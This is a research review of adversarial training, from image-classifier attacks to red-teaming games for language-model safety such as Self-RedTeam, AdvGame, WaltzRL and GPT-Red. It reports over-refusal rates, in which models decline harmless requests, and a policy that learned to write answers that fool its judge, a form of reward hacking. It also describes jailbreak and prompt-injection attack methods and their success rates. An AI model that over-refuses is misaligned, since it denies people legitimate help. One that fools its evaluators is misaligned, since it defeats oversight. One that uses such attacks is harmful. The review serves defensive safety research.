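*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual algorithm optimises a different game from the one its designers intended. The designers care about classification error, which is 1 if the model picks the wrong class and 0 otherwise. Gradient methods cannot optimise this error directly, because it stays constant under most small changes and then jumps. The model and the adversary therefore both optimise a substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

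The substitute works for the model. An error is possible only if the correct class has a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Pushing the loss below that level rules out an error. But the adversary needs the reverse, that a high loss implies an error, and this is false when there are three or more classes. Suppose the adversary can choose between two changes to an image:

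| | Correct class | First wrong class | Second wrong class | Loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| Change 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An adversary that maximises the loss picks change 1, which is harmless. Change 1 takes more probability from the correct class but splits it between the two wrong classes, so the correct class remains the most likely. This could not happen with only two classes, because all the probability the correct class lost would go to the other class. The problem can get worse with more classes. With ten, a model can be right with a loss of almost ln 10 (about 2.30) and wrong with a loss just above ln 2 (about 0.69).

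Robey and colleagues build a classifier in which the permitted input change with the highest loss does not cause an error, but another permitted change does. The classifier has two input numbers, three classes and a simple linear rule. Under the highest-loss change, it gives the correct class a probability of about 0.38 and the other two 0.31 each, so it is still right. Under the other change, the correct class gets 0.40 and the others get 0.15 and 0.45, so the classifier is wrong even though the loss is lower.

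Their remedy is to give the adversary a different objective. Let f be the scores that the model computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The margin of a wrong class j is

$$M_j(x+\delta) \;=\; f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta).$$

The model makes an error if any wrong class has a positive margin, so the adversary looks for the permitted change and wrong class that together give the largest margin. If that margin is negative, no permitted change causes an error. In the table, the largest margin is ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 for change 1 and ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 for change 2, so the adversary now picks change 2, which causes an error. The model still minimises cross-entropy.

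The two players' payoffs no longer sum to zero, which explains the paper's title, but their aims are just as opposed as before. One player still tries to cause errors and the other to prevent them. They need different substitutes for the error because an upper bound on it is useful for reducing it but not for increasing it. The flaw was therefore in how the designers measured the conflict, and using a general-sum game here doesn't mean the players should cooperate.

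Cross-entropy loss, the usual substitute for classification error, can still guarantee robustness on an image. If the adversary finds the highest loss and it is below 0.69, no permitted change to the image can cause an error. Robey and colleagues' claim that the substitute "voids all guarantees" of robustness is therefore too strong. But even for the best models, the highest loss is far above 0.69 on many images, and the change that produces it may be a poor example to train on.

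### How the corrected adversary performs

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. For each wrong class, it searches for the change that most increases that class's margin, then keeps the most successful change. On CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image instead of one, so training against BETA takes considerably more computation than training against PGD.

BETA works well for testing finished models. On nine leading robust classifiers, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It also ran about five times faster on average. Its benefits for training are less clear. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best saved version of each model, chosen using held-out images, and for the last version. APGD is a more elaborate form of PGD.

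| Training method | No attack, best | PGD attack, best | PGD attack, last | APGD attack, best | APGD attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

When BETA and PGD each use 10 steps in training, the best versions of the two models are about equally robust. The last version of the BETA-trained model is more robust than its PGD-trained counterpart, by 5.5 percentage points against PGD attacks but only 1.5 against APGD. Small differences deserve little weight, because PGD did more damage than APGD to the last version of the PGD-trained model, although APGD is meant to be the stronger attack. The main benefit of training with BETA is that the model doesn't get worse towards the end.

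### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this late decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Beyond some point, further training keeps improving the model on attacked training images but makes it worse on attacked images it has not seen. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

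Ordinary image training rarely has this problem, and developers often train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that stopping PGD training early gave the same robustness as TRADES, a newer method that researchers had considered a substantial advance. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms had come from choosing when to stop training.

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the flawed substitute loss that the adversary maximises. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, instead blame an imbalance between the model and the adversary. In their experiments, robust overfitting occurred whenever they cut the learning rate, but not when they kept it constant. They argue that the smaller training steps after a cut let the model memorise details of the altered training images, including misleading patterns that an attacker can exploit on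 new images.

To test this, they collected altered training images that an early version of the model had misclassified. Later versions classified less than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been cut, but most of them correctly if it had. Cutting the learning rate less sharply, strengthening the attack after the cut, and limiting how closely the model could fit the training data each reduced robust overfitting. Their final method showed almost none even after 500 passes through the data.

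The adversary in the main experiment maximised cross-entropy throughout, yet the decline began only when the learning rate fell. This faulty substitute is therefore not enough by itself to cause robust overfitting. But BETA avoided the decline even when the learning rate was cut, so the adversary's objective seems to matter too. The two explanations may be compatible, since BETA could work partly by being a stronger adversary.

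Catastrophic overfitting is a separate and more sudden failure that affects faster training against a one-step attack. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the last version of a model trained this way classified 94% of images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained against and none under APGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong one-step method still collapsed in about half of training runs. With a safeguard added, the method did not collapse in any of four runs and reached about 50% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

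### When the adversary makes the task impossible

Training against an adversary can also fail when the adversary has exactly the payoff its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, designers sometimes let an adversary build the environments in which an agent practises. If the adversary's payoff is the negative of the agent's reward, its best move may be to build a maze with no path to the goal, where the agent always fails and learns nothing.

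Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace failure with regret, the gap between what the learner achieved and what a capable player could have achieved in the same environment. Their method, PAIRED, estimates this by training a second agent alongside the learner. If U is an agent's reward in an environment, then

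$$\text{regret} \;=\; U(\text{second agent})-U(\text{learner}).$$

Suppose the learner would score 0.8 and the second agent 0.9 in an easy maze. In a hard maze they would score 0.2 and 0.9, and in a maze with no solution both would score 0. An adversary rewarded for the learner's failure builds the impossible maze. If it is instead rewarded for regret, which is the second agent's score minus the learner's, it builds the hard maze, where regret is 0.7, compared with 0.1 in the easy maze and 0 in the impossible one. Because faster solutions receive more reward, regret tends to be highest in the easiest maze that the learner cannot yet solve, so the adversary has to build harder mazes as the learner improves.

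This game is still zero-sum, because the adversary and the second agent form a team whose payoff is the regret, and the learner's payoff is minus the regret. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the team plays its best joint reply at equilibrium, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They also proved that minimising worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart.

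In tests on mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the simpler adversary solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. However, PAIRED gives the adversary no reward for building a difficult but solvable maze if the second agent also fails in it, because the estimated regret is then zero.

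An adversary in image classification can also create problems that have no right answer, like the impossible maze. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people would classify only about 90% of all attacked images correctly, because some permitted changes alter what an image shows. A horse, for example, may no longer look like one. The adversary still gets credit for an error when the model doesn't give the original label, even though that label is no longer right.

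Bartoldson and colleagues also used the performance of models of many sizes to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computation developers used. Even reaching the human level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI chips. They concluded that progress would require better algorithms, better model designs, and attacks that preserve an image's meaning.

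### What robustness costs on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that this loss may be unavoidable, because doing well on typical inputs is a different goal from doing well on the worst ones. Some patterns help an ordinarily trained model predict an image's label but are easy for an attacker to change, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them.

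Suppose a classifier can use one of two patterns. The first identifies the class correctly in 95% of images, but an attacker can always make it indicate the wrong class, which reduces accuracy to 0%. The second is right in 85% of images, and an attacker cannot change it. The min-max objective favours the second, but if all errors are equally bad, the second is better only when more than about 11% of images are attacked. The objective does not account for how often attacks occur, because it treats every input as if an attacker had chosen it.

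*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gaps were 4 to 14 points.

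The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, where the permitted changes are half as large, the most robust model scores 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% on attacked ones, and the best ordinary model scores 91.0% on unaltered images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may not include the latest methods.

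Models have become more robust since 2017, but this progress applies to a particular set of permitted changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models against changes measured in several different ways and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A model that withstands many tiny changes spread over an image may be much weaker against a few larger ones.

### Language models and the problem of coverage

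Defining the permitted changes is harder for text, because a request can keep its meaning while every word changes. Many methods for language models avoid the problem by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. For a harmful request x, let h be a harmful answer and r a refusal. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use the loss

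$$\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta).$$

The adversary picks the change δ to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal, and training reduces that relative likelihood. A KL penalty on ordinary conversations limits how much the model's other behaviour changes.

Hu and colleagues argue that training against a worst-case adversary can fail in two ways. The adversary may not find the worst change near a given prompt, or the training data may not include the prompts that matter. Most research has focused on the first problem. As a result, a model may withstand an elaborate attack but answer the same harmful request after a simple rephrasing or translation.

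The method adds a second language model that works backwards from a harmful answer to prompts likely to produce it. The method keeps the most effective prompts for each type of harmful request, then applies the usual attack on the embeddings. The table's attack results cover 100 harmful requests, and an attack on a request counts as successful if any of five kinds of attack draws a harmful answer. XSTest measures over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones), and MMLU tests general knowledge.

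| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 100% | 66% | 64% |
| Llama3-8B | Standard adversarial training | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Llama3-8B | New method | 36% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 100% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Standard adversarial training | 93% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | New method | 18% | 46% | 77% |

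Training on the new prompts without the attack on embeddings left Llama3-8B's attack success rate at 88%, so the improvement depended on both the prompts and the attack. The main drawback is over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. Standard training made Llama3-8B refuse many more harmless requests while barely reducing the overall attack success rate. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading systems.

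Refusing more requests is not a reliable sign of robustness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused about 41% of harmless requests and still complied with about 12% of harmful ones. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that developers could make a given model more robust without increasing its refusals.

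Adversarial training can make AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, less competent. *PIPETTE* (2026) studies training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On 97 tasks with no attack, one small model's success rate fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%, depending on the training method and data. Another's fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. Training on more attacks, or on attacks that succeeded more often during training, did not reliably make the agents more robust, probably because the attacks used too few distinct strategies to prepare the agents for others.

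## Do an attacker and a defender in red-teaming want opposite things?

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. People can do this, but developers increasingly train a language model to do it. The attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the result. The scores are used to train the defender and often the attacker. Unlike the adversary in min-max training on perturbed inputs, which follows a fixed search procedure, the attacker model learns from experience, and its prompts can be any text.

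The right payoff for the attacker is not obvious. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's payoff is the exact opposite of the defender's. In AdvGame, the attacker earns its payoff by making the defender mistake one kind of request for another. WaltzRL replaces the attacker with a second model trained to help the first improve its answers.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a seed prompt to get past the defender's safeguards. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels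 determine the defender's payoff, and the attacker receives the negative of that payoff. Additional rewards for following the required format and for keeping the seed prompt's original intent are separate from this zero-sum payoff.

The design rests on a theorem about an idealised version of this game. Suppose the defender's payoff is −1 for every unsafe answer, at least 0 for every safe answer, and exactly 0 for a plain refusal to any prompt. Then, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average payoff is at least 0 on every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

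The proof takes two steps. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0 against any attacker. It cannot gain by switching to that strategy at equilibrium, so its equilibrium payoff V is at least 0. Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least V against any attacker, including one that always sends the same prompt x:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every } x.$$

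If the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, the bound means that the answer is safe. If its answers vary, the bound covers only their average, as *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, on a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender could give an unsafe answer worth −1 one time in five and safe answers worth 0.5 the rest of the time, and still average 0.2.

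Wen and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by requiring the defender to reply optimally to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. An optimal defender never gives an answer worth less than a refusal, so every answer it gives is safe. This argument doesn't use the attacker's payoff and would work as well in a general-sum game. The opposed payoffs matter more in Self-RedTeam's theorem. The attacker there would exploit any weakness, and this extends the guarantee to prompts it does not currently send.

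Both theorems count an answer as safe if the reward model rates it safe, even when that rating is wrong. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains don't come only from overfitting to one classifier. They trained a model with a classifier from another family and tested it with the original classifier, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than a model trained with the original.

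The theorem also describes an equilibrium without showing that training will reach one. Before Self-RedTeam training, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 74% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a large collection of test prompts. After training, the figure was still 37%. It was 51% for a defender trained in the same way on a fixed set of prompts, so the contest helped, but it left the model far from the equilibrium the theorem describes.

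Part of the benefit probably came from more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

### Why the contest needs harmless requests

A defender that refuses everything scores 0 on every prompt in the idealised game, so it satisfies the theorem. If all the prompts are harmful, training gives it little incentive to do anything else. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a contest built around harmful goals. Attack and defence again have opposed payoffs, and a refusal receives the same top safety score as a safe redirection. Such one-sided contests naturally lead to over-refusal, because neither player's payoff accounts for the needs of people with harmless questions.

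Self-RedTeam therefore uses harmless seeds for half of its training prompts. The attacker rewrites some of them to look suspicious while keeping them harmless, and it scores if the defender refuses. If the rewards for avoiding harm and for refusing correctly are both set to 1, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 for refusing a harmless one. A defender that always refuses averages 1, while one that tells the two kinds apart averages 2.

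This gives the defender a reason to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B without the private reasoning step that normally precedes each move. It answered 98.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which mostly just contain alarming words, but only 52.8% of those in WildJailbreak, which are written to resemble attacks. The original model had answered 98.4% of the WildJailbreak requests. Restoring the reasoning step raised the trained model's rate to 85.2%, and adding supervised training on harmless conversations raised it to 93.6%.

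The type of harmless request also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that mixing generic harmless instructions into safety training still left strong over-refusal, while using harmless requests built from the innocuous parts of harmful prompts gave a much better balance. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes the underlying skill as resolving ambiguity, where a model has to consider the dangerous reading of a request without letting it determine the answer. An attacker that is good at making harmless requests look harmful can supply useful practice.

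### When gibberish counts as a win

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers and defenders do not have exactly opposed interests. Its system, AdvGame, trains the two as separate models at the same time. The ideal response to a harmful request is a "deflection", which withholds the dangerous content but offers safe, related information. A judge compares two of the defender's answers and picks the better deflection if the seed prompt is harmful, or the more compliant answer if it is harmless.

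The simplest way to make this game zero-sum is to reverse the judge's verdicts for the attacker. But the attacker would then succeed whenever the defender gave any bad answer, including gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, and that the resulting defender would not be robust. The adversary that builds mazes with no path to the goal has the same flaw, because it is rewarded for failures from which the other player learns nothing.

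AdvGame instead swaps the two criteria, so the attacker does better when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. In both cases, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which it can't do with gibberish.

The table shows the payoffs for answers to a harmful request, with the defender's payoff first in each cell. The Self-RedTeam column again sets both rewards to 1 and assumes that the classifier labels neither gibberish nor safe help as harmful or as a refusal. The other columns use the 0-to-10 scale on which AdvGame's judge rates deflections before choosing the better one.

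| Defender's answer | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame's scale with opposite payoffs | AdvGame's actual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | −2, 2 | 0 to 2, −2 to 0 | 0 to 2, high |
| Refusal | 2, −2 | 3 to 5, −5 to −3 | 3 to 5, low |
| Gibberish | 0, 0 | 0 to 2, −2 to 0 | 0 to 2, low |
| Safe help | 0, 0 | 8 to 10, −10 to −8 | 8 to 10, low |

If the two players' payoffs are opposite on AdvGame's scale, the attacker gets as much for gibberish as for a harmful answer, so the objection is sound for that game. It applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam, although Paulus and colleagues present that game as the example of the zero-sum approach. Its classifier checks only for harm and refusal, so the attacker gets 0 for gibberish and 2 for a harmful answer.

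Self-RedTeam has a different weakness, in the defender's payoffs. Gibberish earns the defender as much as safe help does, and a flat refusal earns more than either. On a harmless request, gibberish would earn the full 2 points. The payoffs therefore do little to keep answers useful, so the KL penalty and supervised training have to do that.

AdvGame is a general-sum game because both players rank some outcomes in the same order. For example, an answer that deflects a harmful request but leaks minor details scores 6 or 7 for the defender and complies more than gibberish does, so both players should prefer it to gibberish. But they still disagree completely about whether a harmful answer is better than safe help. As with the corrected adversary for image classifiers, the designers changed the payoffs to make the attacks more useful, and the players have no reason to cooperate.

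### How the two systems compare

Paulus and colleagues compared the systems on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The HarmBench column in the table covers harmful requests combined with attacks prepared in advance. "Disguised" requests are WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers a system's answers over a reference model's on demanding ordinary requests.

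| Model | Training | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 55.5 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 |
| Llama | Original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
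| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| Llama | AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer, though the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests. Its advantage over Self-RedTeam mostly held when the attacks adapted to the model under test. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded on 7% and 10% of requests against AdvGame's defender, compared with 37% and 40% against Self-RedTeam's. A third method, which searches for unreadable strings, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25%) than against Self-RedTeam (23%). Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for readable attacks.

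AdvGame's defender refused more harmless requests on Llama, where it turned down about 30% of the disguised ones. General ability fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 69.1% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and from 28.2% to 26.4% on a test of following instructions. Attack prompts from DAN, another collection, succeeded 42% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 32% against Self-RedTeam's.

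Paulus and colleagues think the defender over-refused because the Llama attacker was poor at writing harmless requests that look dangerous, so the defender had too little practice with them. If so, how well harmless seeds protect ordinary users from over-refusal depends on how well the attacker can make those seeds look dangerous.

The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues used a model that Self-RedTeam's developers had released, but for Llama they trained their own with the public code. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama version answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 72.8% in the table. Their version was also less safe on WildJailbreak, with an attack success rate of 21.4%. The two groups used different judges and settings, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

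Results vary even more for latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal representations. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.4% of XSTest's harmless requests before this training and 0.4% after it. Paulus and colleagues found that a released model, made by applying the same method to the earlier Llama 3, answered 62%.

### Did dropping the zero-sum payoff make the difference?

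AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in more than its payoffs. The attacker and defender have separate weights, the judge compares answers in pairs, and the training algorithm is different. AdvGame also generates its training examples with a moving average of each model's recent versions instead of the latest one. The moving average comes from preference games, where it approximates the blended opponent in Nash-MD.

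Paulus and colleagues tested several variants on Qwen. The one closest to Self-RedTeam uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a judge that scores one answer at a time. Each of the other variants changes one part of the main version.

| System | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
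| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Main version, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Main version, answers scored singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Main version, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

AdvGame's GRPO variant has the same payoffs and separate weights as the main version but lacks the pairwise judge and moving average. On HarmBench, the variant beats Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the main version. The payoffs and separate weights may matter more on WildJailbreak, where the variant leads by 18.8 points and the main version by 32.6. But this comparison cannot distinguish the effect of the payoffs from that of the separate weights, and AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also used different judge models.

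The attacker's swapped payoffs were not enough by themselves. When AdvGame kept them but dropped the moving average, it did worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The moving average does not always help either, since adding it to the GRPO variant raised HarmBench attack success from 14.9% to 33.6%.

AdvGame lacks an experiment that gives the attacker the opposite of the defender's payoff and changes nothing else. Without that experiment, the gibberish objection remains a reasonable argument about incentives, but AdvGame's lower attack success rates are not evidence for the objection.

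In *MAGIC*, Wen and colleagues kept the zero-sum safety payoff but gave the attacker and defender separate weights, because training one set of weights towards opposite goals can pull it in conflicting directions. They report better defence than earlier methods, and their baselines included Self-RedTeam. Separate weights might therefore explain part of AdvGame's lead. But *MAGIC*'s attacker also began with supervised training on worked examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate a single change either.

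Another reason Paulus and colleagues separate the weights is that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as a defender.

### Should a judge score answers or compare them?

Pairwise judging appears to explain much of AdvGame's success on Qwen. When a judge scored each answer separately, HarmBench attack success rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, and the Arena-Hard score fell by 5 points. Rewards during training nonetheless looked higher with separate scores. Paulus and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, but note that the two sets of rewards came from different judges. They also saw higher rewards with a smaller judge model.

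A plausible reason for the difference is that safety has no natural unit, so a judge may give a 6 to one answer and a 7 to an equally good answer elsewhere. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the need for a consistent scale. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judging chains of reasoning, where small judge models were close to random when they assessed single answers but much steadier when they compared answers.

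However, comparing pairs doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with a pairwise judge that did not reason before deciding, just as with a judge of single answers. Training with a pairwise judge that did reason produced a policy that scored well with a stronger judge, but on one benchmark the policy did so partly by learning to write answers that fool judges.

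Training with pairs took about six times as long in that study because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers per prompt. Eight answers require 28 comparisons. AdvGame largely avoids this slowdown because its defender gives only two answers to each prompt.

Evidence from outside safety training is mixed too. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech recordings by quality. In experiments on Atari games, neither pairwise nor pointwise training was consistently better. In AdvGame, pairwise judging made the GRPO variant safer but noticeably less useful. So the large gain in AdvGame's main version is good evidence about that system but may not carry over to others.

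### Paying the second model to help

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, gave the second model a different job. In their system, WaltzRL, a conversation model drafts an answer, and a feedback model decides whether the draft is unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. If it is either, the feedback model writes advice and the conversation model revises the draft. The conversation model's payoff, R, is 1 for an answer that is both safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's payoff is

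$$\alpha\,\big(R_{\text{revised}}-R_{\text{draft}}\big)\,L\;+\;\lambda L\;+\;\gamma F,$$

where L is 1 if it classified the draft correctly, F is 1 if its output has the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights. If it classifies a bad draft correctly and its advice leads to a good answer, the improvement term is α. If it flags a good draft by mistake, L is 0, so the term is 0 whatever the advice does to the draft. Multiplying by L stops the feedback model from earning this part of its payoff without learning to recognise problems.

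Zhang and colleagues describe this as a positive-sum game, because good advice benefits both models. Their payoffs still differ, since the conversation model does best when its draft is already good, while the feedback model has more to gain when the draft is bad. This difference is not much of a problem in a single conversation, because the feedback model acts only after the draft exists.

It does complicate training, because the feedback model has fewer mistakes to learn from as the drafts get better. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the feedback model first, with the conversation model frozen, and then trained the two together.

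The tests of WaltzRL used Llama-3.1-8B. FORTRESS and OR-Bench are further collections of test requests. The filter is a separate model that replaces content it classifies as unsafe with a refusal.

| System | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, FORTRESS | Over-refusals, OR-Bench | Over-refusals, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original model with a filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
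| Conversation model trained alone | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Two models without training | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

WaltzRL reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and over-refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the conversation model with the same payoff but without the feedback model achieved most of this improvement, reducing the two rates to 13.2% and 11.9%. The payoff penalises both kinds of mistake, and the training prompts included both attacks and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The feedback model made a larger difference on FORTRESS, where it helped reduce unsafe answers from 22.8% to 6.2%. FORTRESS is also the better test of generalisation, because the training prompts came from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench.

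Good advice involves more than spotting a problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the feedback model with a standard sentence based on the correct label, such as an instruction not to over-refuse. This produced an over-refusal rate of 28.2% on OR-Bench, nearly three times WaltzRL's. They argue that a model which has just refused a request needs a reason to believe that answering is safe.

The effect of rewarding the feedback model for improvement was also less clear-cut than the paper suggests. Rewarding it for the quality of the revised answer instead raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 3.7% to 8.4%, but slightly lowered the average rate of over-refusals, from 7.6% to 6.7%.

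These results don't show that a cooperative game is better than an adversarial one. WaltzRL uses both models after deployment, whereas Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are designed to deploy only the defender. WaltzRL's feedback model intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, but it provides a second chance to catch a mistake. WaltzRL also trained on a fixed set of attack prompts, so it never faced an attacker that learned from its defences. In WaltzRL, a model cooperates with its critic, and developers could use such a critic alongside an attacker whose payoffs oppose the model's.

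### Where the conflict is real

People who try to misuse a model change their methods when the old ones stop working. Wen and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers patch a weakness and new attacks soon appear. A defender that has practised only on a fixed set of attacks may be unprepared for the next ones. In AdvGame, training the attacker to succeed made little difference on HarmBench but cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%.

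OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. This took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and they then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. The attacker mainly practised prompt injection and found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's most robust model yet against prompt injection, but that robustness is "far from solved".

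The attacker's and defender's rewards in red-teaming are usually not exact opposites. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. An attack that only confuses the defender can therefore leave both without a reward. The attacker also earns nothing if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.

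These payoffs are closer to what a real attacker wants. Someone who asks a model for help with a crime wants usable help and gains nothing from gibberish. On harmful requests, AdvGame rewards its attacker for roughly what this person wants. The person's conflict with the developer exists whether or not a training method includes it.

With harmless requests, by contrast, the user and the developer both want the model to give a useful answer. Some attackers might try to make a service refuse its legitimate users, but otherwise a red-teaming attacker that tries to provoke such refusals doesn't represent a real adversary. It is a testing tool that opposes the defender because its designers built it to.

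Ordinary users also have no reason to make their questions look like attacks, so tests with disguised requests probably overstate how often a model will refuse these users. AdvGame's Llama defender refused 30% of the disguised harmless requests, but it answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless requests than the original model did.

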